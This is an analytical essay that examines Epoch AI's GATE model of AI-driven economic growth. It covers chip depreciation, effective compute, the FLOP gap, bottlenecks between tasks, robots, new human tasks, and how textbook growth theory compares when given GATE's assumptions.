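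GATE's 30% depreciation rate comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 graphics chips between 2012 and 2019. The chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. One machine from before the AI boom is weak evidence, but a failure rate is the right measure because GATE counts chips by the operations they perform, and an old chip performs just as many after a better one comes out. A rate that also included falling resale values would count hardware progress twice.

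The last limit is heat. Chips turn electricity into heat, and the Earth can shed only so much of it without warming. GATE caps usable computing power at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, based on the best efficiency that current chip technology could reach and 1% of the energy the planet gives off. Usable compute is

Q ÷ (1 + Q ÷ 2 × 10^38)

so when the stock equals the cap, half of it is usable. The cap is ten factors of ten above the starting stock. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report on current trends, expects the installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3 times a year, and at that pace the stock would take about 28 years to reach the cap. Electricity supply could slow things down much sooner, but GATE has no separate limit for it and leaves that to later versions.

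### Training or running

Each year the planner in GATE divides effective compute between training AI and running it. A developer needs to train a system only once, because the finished system can be copied as often as the developer likes, but each use of the system takes more computing power. GATE adds each year's training compute to a cumulative total, which it treats as the size of the largest training run.

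Using more computing power to run an AI system can partly make up for using less to train it, as when a chess program searches further ahead before it moves. GATE assumes that using 100 times as much computing power per task has the same effect as a training run ten times larger. It caps this substitution at 100,000 times the computing power per task, equivalent to a training run about 300 times larger.

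The model also assumes that a larger system can do hard tasks with less running compute than a smaller one, because the smaller one has to search for longer. Golub asks for more evidence of this and points out that developers generally charge the highest prices per word for their largest models, so any saving has to come from solving problems in fewer steps.

In GATE, all computing power goes to training or running AI, and research needs only money. Real developers also use a lot of computing power for experiments. GATE's planner can put any share of the world's chips into one training run, but real chips belong to many competing owners. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power.

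Treating computing power separately matters because training runs have been growing faster than the stock of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used for the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasts. If training runs and the chip stock both kept growing at their recent rates, one run would need every AI chip in the world within five to seven years. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the chip stock. Models that track the chip stock can show this slowdown, unlike those that just extend the training trend.

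### What one kind of capital leaves out

Most of the ten-year estimates don't include a stock of chips. The model by Korinek and colleagues includes only one kind of capital, which loses 5% of its value a year. They list this among their simplifications. In their model, as in the ten-year estimates, the forecaster decides in advance how much AI improves, so buying more chips cannot make AI more capable.

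The differences in price trend and lifespan have a large effect on how much equipment has to earn. Rental income has to cover a normal return, wear and any fall in the equipment's price. Korinek and colleagues assume a normal return of 6.5% a year, so with 5% wear, $100 of their capital has to earn $11.50 a year. Chips with GATE's default values lose 30% a year to failures, and the price of computing power falls by about 27.5% a year, so at the same return, $100 of chips has to earn about $64 a year.

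The owner of ordinary capital therefore keeps 57 cents of each dollar it earns, while the owner of chips keeps only 10 cents, because the rest covers replacing the chips and their falling price. If an AI boom consists mostly of chips, a model with one kind of capital overstates how much of the extra output people could consume or save. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, income from capital in 2030 is 81% higher than it would be without AI. Much less of that would be left after replacement costs if the new capital were chips.

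Combining computing power with other capital is a reasonable simplification for forecasts of modest change up to 2030, as long as chips are a small part of the economy. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If investment stayed at that share and everything it bought lost 30% of its value each year, the stock would never exceed about 5% of annual GDP. Korinek and colleagues put total capital at 3.5 times GDP, so computing power would be between 1% and 2% of the total, or somewhat more because data centre buildings last longer than chips.

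It works less well for rapid change, because the results then depend on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the return on capital. Under this assumption, GDP in their extreme scenario is 32% higher than it would be without AI. The gain is 21% if the capital stock grows by only 1% for each 1% rise in the return, and 43% if the economy can add any amount of capital at an unchanged return. In their more moderate scenario, the gain ranges only from 6% to 10%.

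Where chips fall in that range depends on the time horizon. Supply responds weakly over a year or two because factories limit it, but strongly over ten years, as new factories open and each dollar buys far more computing power. GATE models the short-run response with steep adjustment costs and the long-run response with hardware research.

### Does effective compute predict what AI can do?

This detail is useful only if effective compute is a good guide to what AI can do. *GATE* argues that hardly anything else predicts AI progress as well, and first cites a historical example. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computer vision systems had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the brain that handles sight. At the rate computers were improving, they would close this gap in about 40 years, and computer vision did become impressive around that time.

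Better evidence came in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models. These simple formulas predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from, which together determine how much computing power training takes. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues improved the formulas in 2022. Developers could now use small test runs to forecast a large model's loss.

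Scaling laws describe what happens when the method stays the same. To allow for better methods, GATE relies on studies of how quickly they reduce the computing power needed for a fixed result. One study of image recognition found that the computing power needed halves every 16 months, another found 9 months, and a study of language models found about 8 months. GATE's default is close to a halving every year.

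More recent evidence gives algorithms a larger role. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By comparison, GATE puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 operations, and growth of four- to fivefold a year would have taken that well above 5 × 10^26 by the end of 2026.

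A sixfold yearly gain in software efficiency is a continuous growth rate of 1.79, compared with GATE's 0.70. In the earlier example with no new chips, effective compute would then more than quadruple in the first year instead of growing by 48%. With chip capacity growing 2.3-fold a year, software would account for about two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, compared with a little under half at GATE's default.

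All of this is consistent with the idea of effective compute, which counts algorithms as well as chips, but it makes the idea harder to test. Researchers can count chips directly, but they infer the efficiency of algorithms from how much AI improved beyond what extra computing power would explain. If they then include that efficiency in effective compute, the measure will match past ability almost by definition. It can still fail as a forecast, and the more progress depends on algorithms, the more the forecast depends on efficiency gains that nobody can observe in advance.

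### When better AI doesn't follow from lower loss

The scaling laws describe loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. He considers loss an excellent research tool but not a sufficient measure of progress.

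According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 model (about 0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower score (137 compared with 149). The o3 model is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

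GATE can partly accommodate this, since its effective compute covers every stage of training and includes the gains from longer running time. Epoch AI notes that using more computing power for reinforcement learning improves reasoning models, so scale still matters. But the original evidence for a smooth link between computing power and ability came from measurements of loss, and a lower loss no longer reliably means a more capable system.

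GATE's research equation also cannot easily produce a jump in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its own index of ability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models. In GATE, with λ at 0.14, doubling the growth rate of software efficiency through spending alone would require about 140 times the research budget. The equation describes steady improvement and does not include single inventions that change the pace.

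Jumps like this make the timing of GATE's results less reliable, though they don't necessarily make its growth rates too high. The reasoning models arrived sooner than a smooth curve would suggest, and the next such invention might come early or late. Epoch AI likewise advises using GATE for the general pattern of automation and not for exact figures.

### Missing data and a single measure of progress

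*GATE* also acknowledges that it has no separate input for data, although AI needs examples to learn from as well as chips. If suitable data run out, more computing power may not help, and the model's dates for automation would be too early. The risk is greatest for physical work, where someone has to collect the data by moving real objects or running experiments.

Epoch AI has since argued that a shortage of data will probably not stop progress before 2030. In its report on current trends, it expects developers to have enough public text, images, video and other material for at least a few more years. Developers can also use computing power to produce more data, by having reasoning models attempt problems and then training them on the correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and is much less useful for teaching a robot a physical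 task such as fitting pipes.

GATE also reduces all algorithmic progress to one number, S, although algorithms can improve in different ways. Some advances mainly lower the cost of tasks that AI can already do. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which makes existing tasks cheaper but does little to extend the range. Other advances open up new tasks without making the old ones cheaper. In GATE, an increase in S does both at once. Gains can also depend on scale. A method that halves the cost of training a tiny model might cut the cost of training a huge one to a tenth.

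Part of the work of training also has to happen in sequence, so adding more chips doesn't always help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, whose 2024 study GATE cites, found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. By default, GATE assumes AI needs 10^36.5 effective operations of training to do every task. If software reaches its ceiling and developers use as much running time as the model allows, this falls to about 10^30 actual operations, which is still within the range where these delays could limit training. GATE doesn't include this limit, so its default path to full automation assumes engineers will find a way round it.

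### Does the economy accumulate digital workers?

Golub's one real disagreement with GATE is over the phrase "digital workers" and the idea that an economy can accumulate them. He argues that an economy instead accumulates ideas, software and specialised machines. A digital worker is one copy of a program working on one problem, and its owner can start it or shut it down at will.

GATE's equations support him. The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it, divided by the computing power needed to match one person. By default, the hardest tasks need 10^24 operations a year for each worker, so the starting stock of 10^28 would support 10,000 workers if AI could already do such tasks. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips support 20,000. The extra 10,000 workers come from a research idea that applies to every chip at once, not from accumulation.

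*GATE* concedes that the phrase is a metaphor and that building up computing power resembles building up ordinary capital. The paper keeps the phrase because the mathematics is simpler and because it stresses what the paper sees as new about AI, that it could eventually replace people in every kind of work. The paper adds that other ways of writing the model, such as letting AI become a gradually better substitute for people on each task, would give similar predictions.

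That defence seems right about the size of the growth effect, because output depends on how much work gets done, not on what economists call the thing that does it. Korinek and colleagues assign automated tasks to capital, and their model can also produce fast growth. But Golub's wording describes the costs better, because chips fail and have to be bought again, while an ordinary workforce lasts for decades. If a country stopped buying chips and software stopped improving, it would lose half of its digital workforce in a little over two years.

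## What follows from assuming that AI can do every task?

Digital workers raise output only in the tasks that AI can do, so GATE needs a rule for what share of tasks that is. Epoch AI assumed that the share eventually reaches 100%, and the simulations show what would follow from that assumption.

### How computing power turns into automation

GATE ranks all the tasks in the economy, physical and mental, from easiest to hardest for AI, without specifying what any of them are. Harder tasks take more training compute, and a system that can do one task can also do all the easier ones.

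Below a threshold of training compute, AI can do only the tasks it could do at the start. Above the threshold, the share of tasks rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective training compute, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points until the share reaches 100%. The FLOP gap is the number of factors of ten between the threshold and full automation. Between those two points,

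f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ G

where f is the share of tasks AI can do, f₀ is the share at the start, C is training compute, C₀ is the threshold and G is the FLOP gap.

Suppose that full automation takes 10^36 operations and the FLOP gap is 8 orders of magnitude. Automation then starts at 10^28 operations. At 10^32, AI can do half of the tasks that it could not do at the start, so if the starting share was 10%, it can now do 55% of all tasks. Automating the other half takes another 10,000-fold increase in operations.

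*GATE* gives these default values, along with the range that users can choose from:

| Setting | Default | Range | Where the default comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 operations | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's 2020 comparison with biology |
| Share of tasks AI can do at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Past spending on computing, and US automation from 1987 to 2017 |
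| FLOP gap, as a share of the distance from the largest training run in early 2025 to full automation | 55% | 40% to 80% | Where another decade of growth in training would lead |

The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is 10.8 factors of ten short of full automation. The FLOP gap, which is the distance between the start of automation and full automation, is 55% of that, or 5.9 factors of ten. Automation therefore starts at about 10^30.5 operations, and each further factor of ten adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks automated. If effective training compute grew tenfold a year, AI would go from the start of automation to full automation in about six years. That growth rate is close to the recent growth of training runs combined with GATE's default software progress.

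Epoch AI took the idea of the FLOP gap from Davidson's 2023 report, and Korinek and Suh use a similar rule in the model behind their 18% estimate. Nobody has much evidence for the numbers, though. Epoch AI says in its documentation that the evidence for the FLOP gap is weak and that the gap is one of the settings that most affect the results.

The shape of the line relating training compute to the share of tasks AI can do also matters, especially near 100%. With the default values, going from 99% of tasks to 100% takes only 16% more training compute, the same proportional increase as going from 50% to 51%. If the last few tasks were much harder to automate, that final step would take a larger increase. *GATE* justifies the straight line by its simplicity and notes that any other curve could be used in the model.

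*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives full automation as a result instead of assuming it. In its model, AI improves by learning from data, and the economy always moves towards full automation if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, however little data it starts with. Unlike in GATE, however, the economy approaches 100% automation without ever reaching it.

### How tasks hold each other back

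With its default settings, GATE's production function is

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

This is the textbook formula with slightly different exponents and with effective labour, E, in place of ordinary labour. Total factor productivity, A, stays constant, and K leaves out chips. Effective labour combines the work of people and digital workers across all tasks:

E = (average of Tᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

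Tᵢ is the amount of work done on task i. It equals the number of people working on the task plus, if AI can do the task, the number of digital workers working on it. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well tasks can replace one another, and GATE requires it to be negative, which keeps the elasticity of substitution below one. The tasks with the least work done on them therefore have the most influence on the total.

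An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of −1, which makes the arithmetic easy:

E = 1 ÷ (average of 1/Tᵢ)

With one unit of human work on every task, effective labour is 1. If AI then supplies unlimited work on a share f of the tasks, 1/Tᵢ is zero for those tasks, and only the remaining share, 1 − f, counts towards the average.

If the displaced workers cannot change jobs, each remaining task still gets one unit of work. The average is 1 − f, and effective labour rises to 1/(1 − f). If they can move freely, the whole workforce spreads over the remaining tasks, so each gets 1/(1 − f) units and effective labour rises to 1/(1 − f)^2. The table shows both cases, and the same calculation for GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6.

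| Share of tasks automated | Workers move freely, elasticity 0.5 | Workers cannot move, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move freely, GATE's default | Workers cannot move, GATE's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times | 350 times | 35 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times | 120,000 times | 1,200 times |

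These figures are ceilings on effective labour, and more computing power cannot raise them. Output rises by less at first. If effective labour quadruples and capital stays the same, output rises to about 2.5 times its original level. It quadruples only once capital has quadrupled too.

The ceiling rises faster as automation proceeds. With an elasticity of 0.5 and free movement, increasing the share of tasks automated from 0% to 10% raises the ceiling by 23%, going from 50% to 60% raises it by 56%, and going from 80% to 90% raises it by 300%. Growth can therefore speed up even if automation proceeds at a steady pace.

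If AI can do every task, output has no ceiling. The economy can add digital workers to every task and build capital alongside them, so growth depends only on how fast it can do both. This assumes that nothing else is scarce. GATE lets users give land and natural resources a weight of up to 0.3 in production, which would bring back diminishing returns, but the default weight is zero.

### Why Epoch AI came to see bottlenecks as weaker

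Potlogea and Ho tested how much these bottlenecks slow growth in the model. In the default run, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It reaches 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. They had expected explosive growth from full automation, but not such fast growth well before it.

They then switched on three options that make the model's forecasts more conservative. One reduces the return on research, because the firms that pay for it capture only part of the benefit. Another makes investors unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With these options on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century, and it still becomes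 explosive around full automation. Growth usually also became explosive when tasks were much harder to substitute for one another, so Potlogea and Ho concluded that Baumol effects are "overrated".

The default values explain much of this result. The easiest tasks take very little computing power. If all the chips in the starting stock ran AI, they could supply over 100 digital workers for every person now doing the easiest 30% of tasks. AI's output on these tasks is then practically unlimited, and the economy is already close to its ceiling. Further growth has to come mostly from automating more tasks, which raises the ceiling.

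Growth then depends on how quickly automation spreads. With GATE's default elasticity and free movement, raising the share of automated tasks from 10% to 30% raises the ceiling by 89%. The ceiling rises by 24% a year if this takes three years, but by only 1.6% a year if it takes forty. The bottleneck is equally strong in both cases, so Potlogea and Ho's result shows that fast automation can overcome bottlenecks, not that bottlenecks are weak in general.

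Mainstream work on the same mechanism gives much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also assume an elasticity well below one, and let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy develop as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last of the tasks that hold output back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth will speed up only once the vast majority of these "weak links" are gone.

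Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists see as a serious constraint. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because GATE has weak links too. The two sides differ more on how soon AI will remove them.

Under GATE's default straight-line rule, AI automates the last tasks quickly. With an elasticity of 0.5, effective labour can rise a hundredfold at 90% automation if workers can move freely between tasks, but only at 99% if they cannot. Getting from 90% to 99% takes only about four times as much training compute under this rule, which helps to explain why *GATE* describes the effect of job-switching on growth as typically modest. If the last tasks were much harder to automate than the rest, keeping workers in place would matter far more.

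All three of the cautious options also assume full automation. The option for uncertain automation, for example, changes what investors expect, but AI still eventually does every task in Potlogea and Ho's run. The tests therefore can't show how much a permanent bottleneck would matter. Potlogea and Ho left the options out of the default run partly because they worried that adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal would force the model to give a particular answer. Assuming full automation could also force an answer, in the opposite direction, because it guarantees that every bottleneck between tasks eventually disappears.

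Users can also cap automation at, for example, 80% of tasks. According to Epoch AI, if the cap is high enough, the results are generally similar until automation reaches it. The ceiling calculation supports this. At the default elasticity, and if workers move freely, going from 10% to 80% of tasks raises the ceiling about 45-fold, which leaves room for roughly fourteen years of growth at 30% a year. Growth that fast can therefore last many years without full automation, but it can't continue indefinitely.

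### If AI only ever does part of the work

Acemoglu estimates that AI will take over tasks making up 4.6% of the economy within ten years. Even if AI did unlimited amounts of that work for free, effective labour would rise by only about 10%, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and workers who can move freely between tasks. Growth could not take off unless AI also spread to other tasks, however good it became at these.

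History suggests that growth depends heavily on automation spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, but machines and people had kept improving at the same rates, 87% of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is uncertain because they used a ChatGPT research tool to work out which tasks each industry had automated and when, a step they call heroic. Still, it is a good reason to doubt forecasts that hold the automated share of tasks fixed for long, though it doesn't show that the share will reach 100%.

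Firms might also choose to automate only part of a job, even where AI could do more, because the last part can cost more to automate than the worker's time is worth. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how much human work AI can replace as a firm spends more on adapting a model to a task. When the task is to sort items into two categories, a small system replaces 80% of the labour and a medium one 91%. With 500 categories, a 1% increase in training steps raises the share replaced by 0.54% for the small system and 0.11% for the medium one.

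This argument is about costs at a given time, however, and cheaper computing power would move the point at which firms stop. GATE also allows for such choices to some extent. Its automation rule gives the share of tasks that AI can do, and the planner then decides how much computing power to use on each.

### New tasks for people

GATE's list of tasks never changes, but in the past, new kinds of work appeared as machines took over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that new tasks in which people have an advantage counterbalance automation. They call this the reinstatement effect, and in their framework it always raises both the demand for labour and labour's share of income.

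If new human tasks appeared as fast as AI automated existing ones, the automated share of tasks would stay the same and the ceiling would not rise. AI could improve for decades without the economy moving closer to full automation. Some economists therefore expect new work to prevent full automation.

Whether they are right depends on whether AI could do the new tasks too. Under GATE's assumption, a new task would fall somewhere on the line from easy to hard, and AI could do it after enough training. In the past, engineers had to design a machine for each new job, which gave people years of work before automation caught up. An AI system that could learn most jobs from examples and instructions might catch up much sooner.

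History also shows that new tasks don't automatically keep pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that over the three decades before their study, automation displaced workers faster than it had before, while new tasks brought fewer of them back. This trend comes from one country under older technology, so it is weak evidence of where the balance between displacement and new tasks will settle.

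Like AI forecasting groups, Jones and Tonetti use a fixed set of tasks, because in a model where every task is essential, adding one can easily reduce output. They instead treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, people have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This works well for farming, but it is harder to match a newer job such as software testing to an old task.

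Golub asks for a fuller discussion of how new tasks would affect GATE's main predictions. One of his examples is taking part in trials of AI-developed medicines. That task needs a human body, so no amount of training would let AI do it.

### Physical work and robots

The announcement of *GATE* acknowledges that the model assumes AI without a body can replace people in every task, although in practice many tasks would need robots or other equipment. The model has no stock of robots, so a digital worker that mends roofs costs only the computing power to run it.

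Suppose that physical work makes up a third of all tasks and AI can do everything else. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, effective labour could rise up to ninefold if office workers moved freely into physical jobs, and up to threefold if they couldn't. Either increase would transform the economy, but growth would slow as effective labour approached its limit.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottlenecks to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. If the economy's computing power has an upper limit, people can keep some physical jobs because automating them costs too much. If computing power can grow forever, human work is sure to last only under the much stronger assumption that at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost.

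Few physical jobs seem likely to meet that condition. People do them with ordinary materials and a modest amount of energy, and factories can build robots just as they build other machines. So the lack of robots suggests that GATE's dates are too early and its costs too low, more than it suggests that full automation is impossible. *GATE* says that modelling physical work separately would be highly speculative, because nobody has good measurements of its economic value or of how robots would turn computing power into work. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a first version, but the omission weakens any result that depends on when automation is complete.

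### Jobs that law or custom reserves for people

Rules might prevent even a perfectly capable AI system from doing some jobs. *GATE* mentions lawyers and judges as examples, and lists such rules among the bottlenecks that later versions may include.

Protecting a few professions would do little to prevent a long period of fast growth. If the law reserved 1% of tasks for people, effective labour could still rise a hundredfold with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, even if nobody changed jobs. Requiring a person to approve every loan, prescription or building design could slow growth much more, because the rule would cover more of the economy and firms could not avoid it. Governments can change such rules, and pressure to do so would probably increase as more output was lost. But voters might accept the lost output to keep people responsible for important decisions.

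Customers may also prefer human workers. In an essay on Baumol effects, Coey (2025) points out that if someone wants a service because a human provides it, no technology can offer a perfect substitute. He thinks the extent of this demand will shape the future economy. This demand could matter more as people get richer, since they would have more to spend on the few things still scarce.

Coey also gives two reasons not to overstate such limits. The first is that innovation can turn poor substitutes into good ones. Baumol's example of work that never gets more productive was a string quartet, which still needs four players to perform a piece. But recordings now give most listeners a good substitute for live performance. When one part of the economy lags far behind the rest, inventors have a strong incentive to find ways around it.

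The second is that people can gain a lot even when measured growth is slow. In Coey's example, workers become ever more productive at writing computer code but no better at building houses. Growth can fade to zero even if people are somewhat willing to swap one for the other, because code becomes so cheap that it makes up almost none of total spending. Yet people then have a vast amount of code, and may be much better off than they would appear from measured growth. This is a good argument that AI could transform lives despite bottlenecks, but it doesn't support the claim of 30% growth, which is about measured output.

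The GATE model has only one kind of output, so it can't represent a shift in spending from cheap automated goods to expensive human services. *GATE* acknowledges that distinguishing between the two might strengthen Baumol effects.

### Can one number describe how people and AI work together?

GATE holds ρ constant throughout the simulation. Golub praises the model for including bottlenecks at all, but considers the constant ρ one of its significant limitations. The relationship between people and AI is likely to change as AI improves. At first, AI might do routine work for experienced professionals and make their time more valuable. Later it might supervise those professionals or replace them. Golub suspects that many of GATE's qualitative predictions could change if ρ varied over time or differed widely between parts of the economy.

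The ceiling on effective labour depends heavily on the substitution parameter ρ and on whether workers can move between tasks. GATE lets users set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2. If 90% of tasks are automated and workers can move freely between tasks, the ceiling is about 16 times the starting level when ρ is −5, about 350 times at the default of −0.65, and a million times at −0.2. If workers can't move and ρ is −5, the same automation raises effective labour by at most 58%.

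Once AI can do every task, the ceiling disappears whatever the value of ρ. This is probably why Potlogea and Ho found that stronger bottlenecks usually failed to prevent explosive growth. Golub's objection therefore applies mainly to the years before full automation, but Epoch AI designed GATE to describe those years. *GATE* acknowledges that the real relationship is more complex and will change over time.

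### The end of the line

Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to predict poorly both near full automation and after it. One reason for caution is that the hardest tasks take so much computing power to run that AI may be able to do every task before there is enough to do them all on a large scale. With GATE's default values, matching the whole human workforce on every task would take about 17,000 times the starting stock of effective compute.

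That figure rests on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, which Epoch AI raised by a factor of 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient. The computing needed to run the hardest tasks could be 100 times higher or lower within Epoch AI's plausible range. Matching the human workforce could therefore take from about 200 to more than a million times the starting stock of computing power. This uncertainty matters most near full automation, when growth is fastest, because the ceiling is then very high and the supply of digital workers becomes the main limit on growth.

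In GATE, AI training stops after full automation. Training is useful in the model mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do, and by then AI can do all of them. Epoch AI points out that real developers might keep training AI, since there may be valuable work that no person has ever been able to do.

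## Does standard growth theory agree when given the same assumptions?

GATE has two unusual features, the assumption that AI will eventually do every task and a detailed account of chips and training. A simple way to test which one produces the fast growth is to put the assumption into a textbook model without the detail.

### Growth when machines replace all labour

The growth model that most economics students learn first comes from Robert Solow. People save a fixed share of output, their savings pay for new capital, and some of the existing capital wears out each year:

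change in K per year = s × Y − δ × K

where K is capital, Y is output, s is the saving rate and δ is the share of capital that wears out. With the textbook production function, Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, doubling the capital raises output by only 23%, because the number of workers stays the same. Wear doubles, however. In the end all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops unless technology improves or the workforce grows.

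If machines can do all the work, the economy can double its machine workers along with its other capital, and output doubles too. Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = B × K

where B is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. Economists call this an AK model, after the letters they usually use. Putting it into Solow's equation and dividing by K gives

growth rate = s × B − δ

Suppose people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, saving adds 8.3% to the capital stock and wear removes 5%, so the economy grows by about 3%. For 30% growth, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year.

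Full automation therefore doesn't cause explosive growth by itself. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, capital is worth 3.5 times GDP, so each dollar of capital produces about 29 cents a year. If machines took over all work and each dollar of capital still produced that much, growth would be about 2%. Growth that continues without new technology or extra people would be a large change in theory, but it wouldn't be noticeable in the growth statistics.

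RAND, an American research organisation, also used established growth theory to compare AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them completely. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, and a median of 2.6.

### How cheap the machines have to be

The output from each dollar of capital depends mainly on the price of a machine that can do one person's work. Take an economy in which the average worker produces $100,000 a year using $350,000 of capital. If machines replace the workers, and firms divide their capital between machine workers and other equipment in the most productive way, the textbook formula gives these growth rates:

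| Price of a machine that does one person's work | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $0.11 | −2% |
| $240,000 | $0.20 | 0% |
| $117,000 | $0.33 | 3% |
| $50,000 | $0.61 | 10% |
| $15,000 | $1.40 | 30% |

Firms would start replacing people long before machines were cheap enough for fast growth. A worker in this economy earns about $70,000 a year. If capital earns a 6.5% return and machines wear out at 5% a year, a $600,000 machine that replaces one worker costs $69,000 a year, so it is just worth buying. But an economy that ran only on these machines would shrink, because they produce too little to pay for their own replacement. For 30% growth, the machines would have to be 40 times cheaper.

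GATE models chips in enough detail to provide this missing price. By default, the hardest tasks take 10^24 operations a year for each digital worker, which costs $1 million at the list price of chips. At the model's starting rates of hardware and software progress, the price falls by about 62% a year and would reach $15,000 in a little over four years. Chips wear out faster than other capital, so the price would have to fall further, to about $9,000, for 30% growth. At the same pace, that would take only about six months longer. The extra cost of expanding quickly would cause further delay, and so would research getting harder over time.

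So GATE's fast growth follows from standard growth theory if AI can do all the work and its price falls quickly. The assumption about price is the doubtful one. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* acknowledges that nobody knows how much computing power it takes to replace a worker, or how much robots and other equipment would add to the cost. Heavy demand could also push up the price of chips, although Epoch AI thinks better hardware will very likely bring large price reductions.

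### What growth theorists have derived

The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) brings several kinds of growth model into one framework. Trammell and Korinek consider it a robust result that automating production alone would have dramatic effects, because machines could then reproduce themselves.

The 2% or 3% figures above assume that technology does not improve. Steady technical progress gives steady growth in an ordinary economy, but it makes growth speed up in a fully automated one, because each improvement raises the output from every dollar of capital. If TFP rose by 1% a year, growth would climb from 3% to 30% in about 140 years. If machine workers also became 10% cheaper each year, the climb would take about 17 years.

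Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked in 2019 whether growth could accelerate without limit. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise their simplest case, in which a machine improves itself at a rate that depends on how capable it already is. If each improvement is harder to make than the last, growth fades towards zero. If improvements get easier, capability becomes infinite within a finite time. Suppose growth starts at 3% a year and doubles whenever capability doubles. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the next 8 and the next 4, and the total approaches about 33 years. Capability can't actually become infinite, so the result means that growth would accelerate until it hit some limit the equation leaves out.

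The same three economists also showed how bottlenecks could prevent this. Growth can stay bounded even as automation approaches 100%, according to the summary in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and workers who can change jobs freely, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year raises the ceiling on effective labour by 2% a year. After a century, machines do 63% of the tasks that people did at the start, yet growth is still 2%. For growth to reach 11%, AI would have to take over 5% of the remaining tasks every year.

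Phil Trammell, who now heads economics at Epoch AI, reviewed the work for the expert-review service The Unjournal and called it the best economics paper yet on its subject. Epoch AI's economists and the theorists who stress bottlenecks share much of their literature.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the source of the 18% estimate, an economy can behave like an AK model before AI can do every task. While AI can do only a few tasks, people are scarce because they have to do all the rest. Once AI can do enough tasks, there are more than enough people for the tasks only humans can do, so some go back to work that machines could also do. They then compete with machines, and their wages fall to what a machine would cost. Adding machines is then as good as adding people, so capital no longer has diminishing returns. This lasts only while automation stays ahead of investment. If the economy builds enough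 machines for all the tasks they can do, human work becomes scarce again.

In Epoch AI's own review of the theory, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons to expect growth about ten times faster than today's. AI workers would bring back increasing returns to scale, their number could rise very quickly, and rapid automation could produce a large jump in output.

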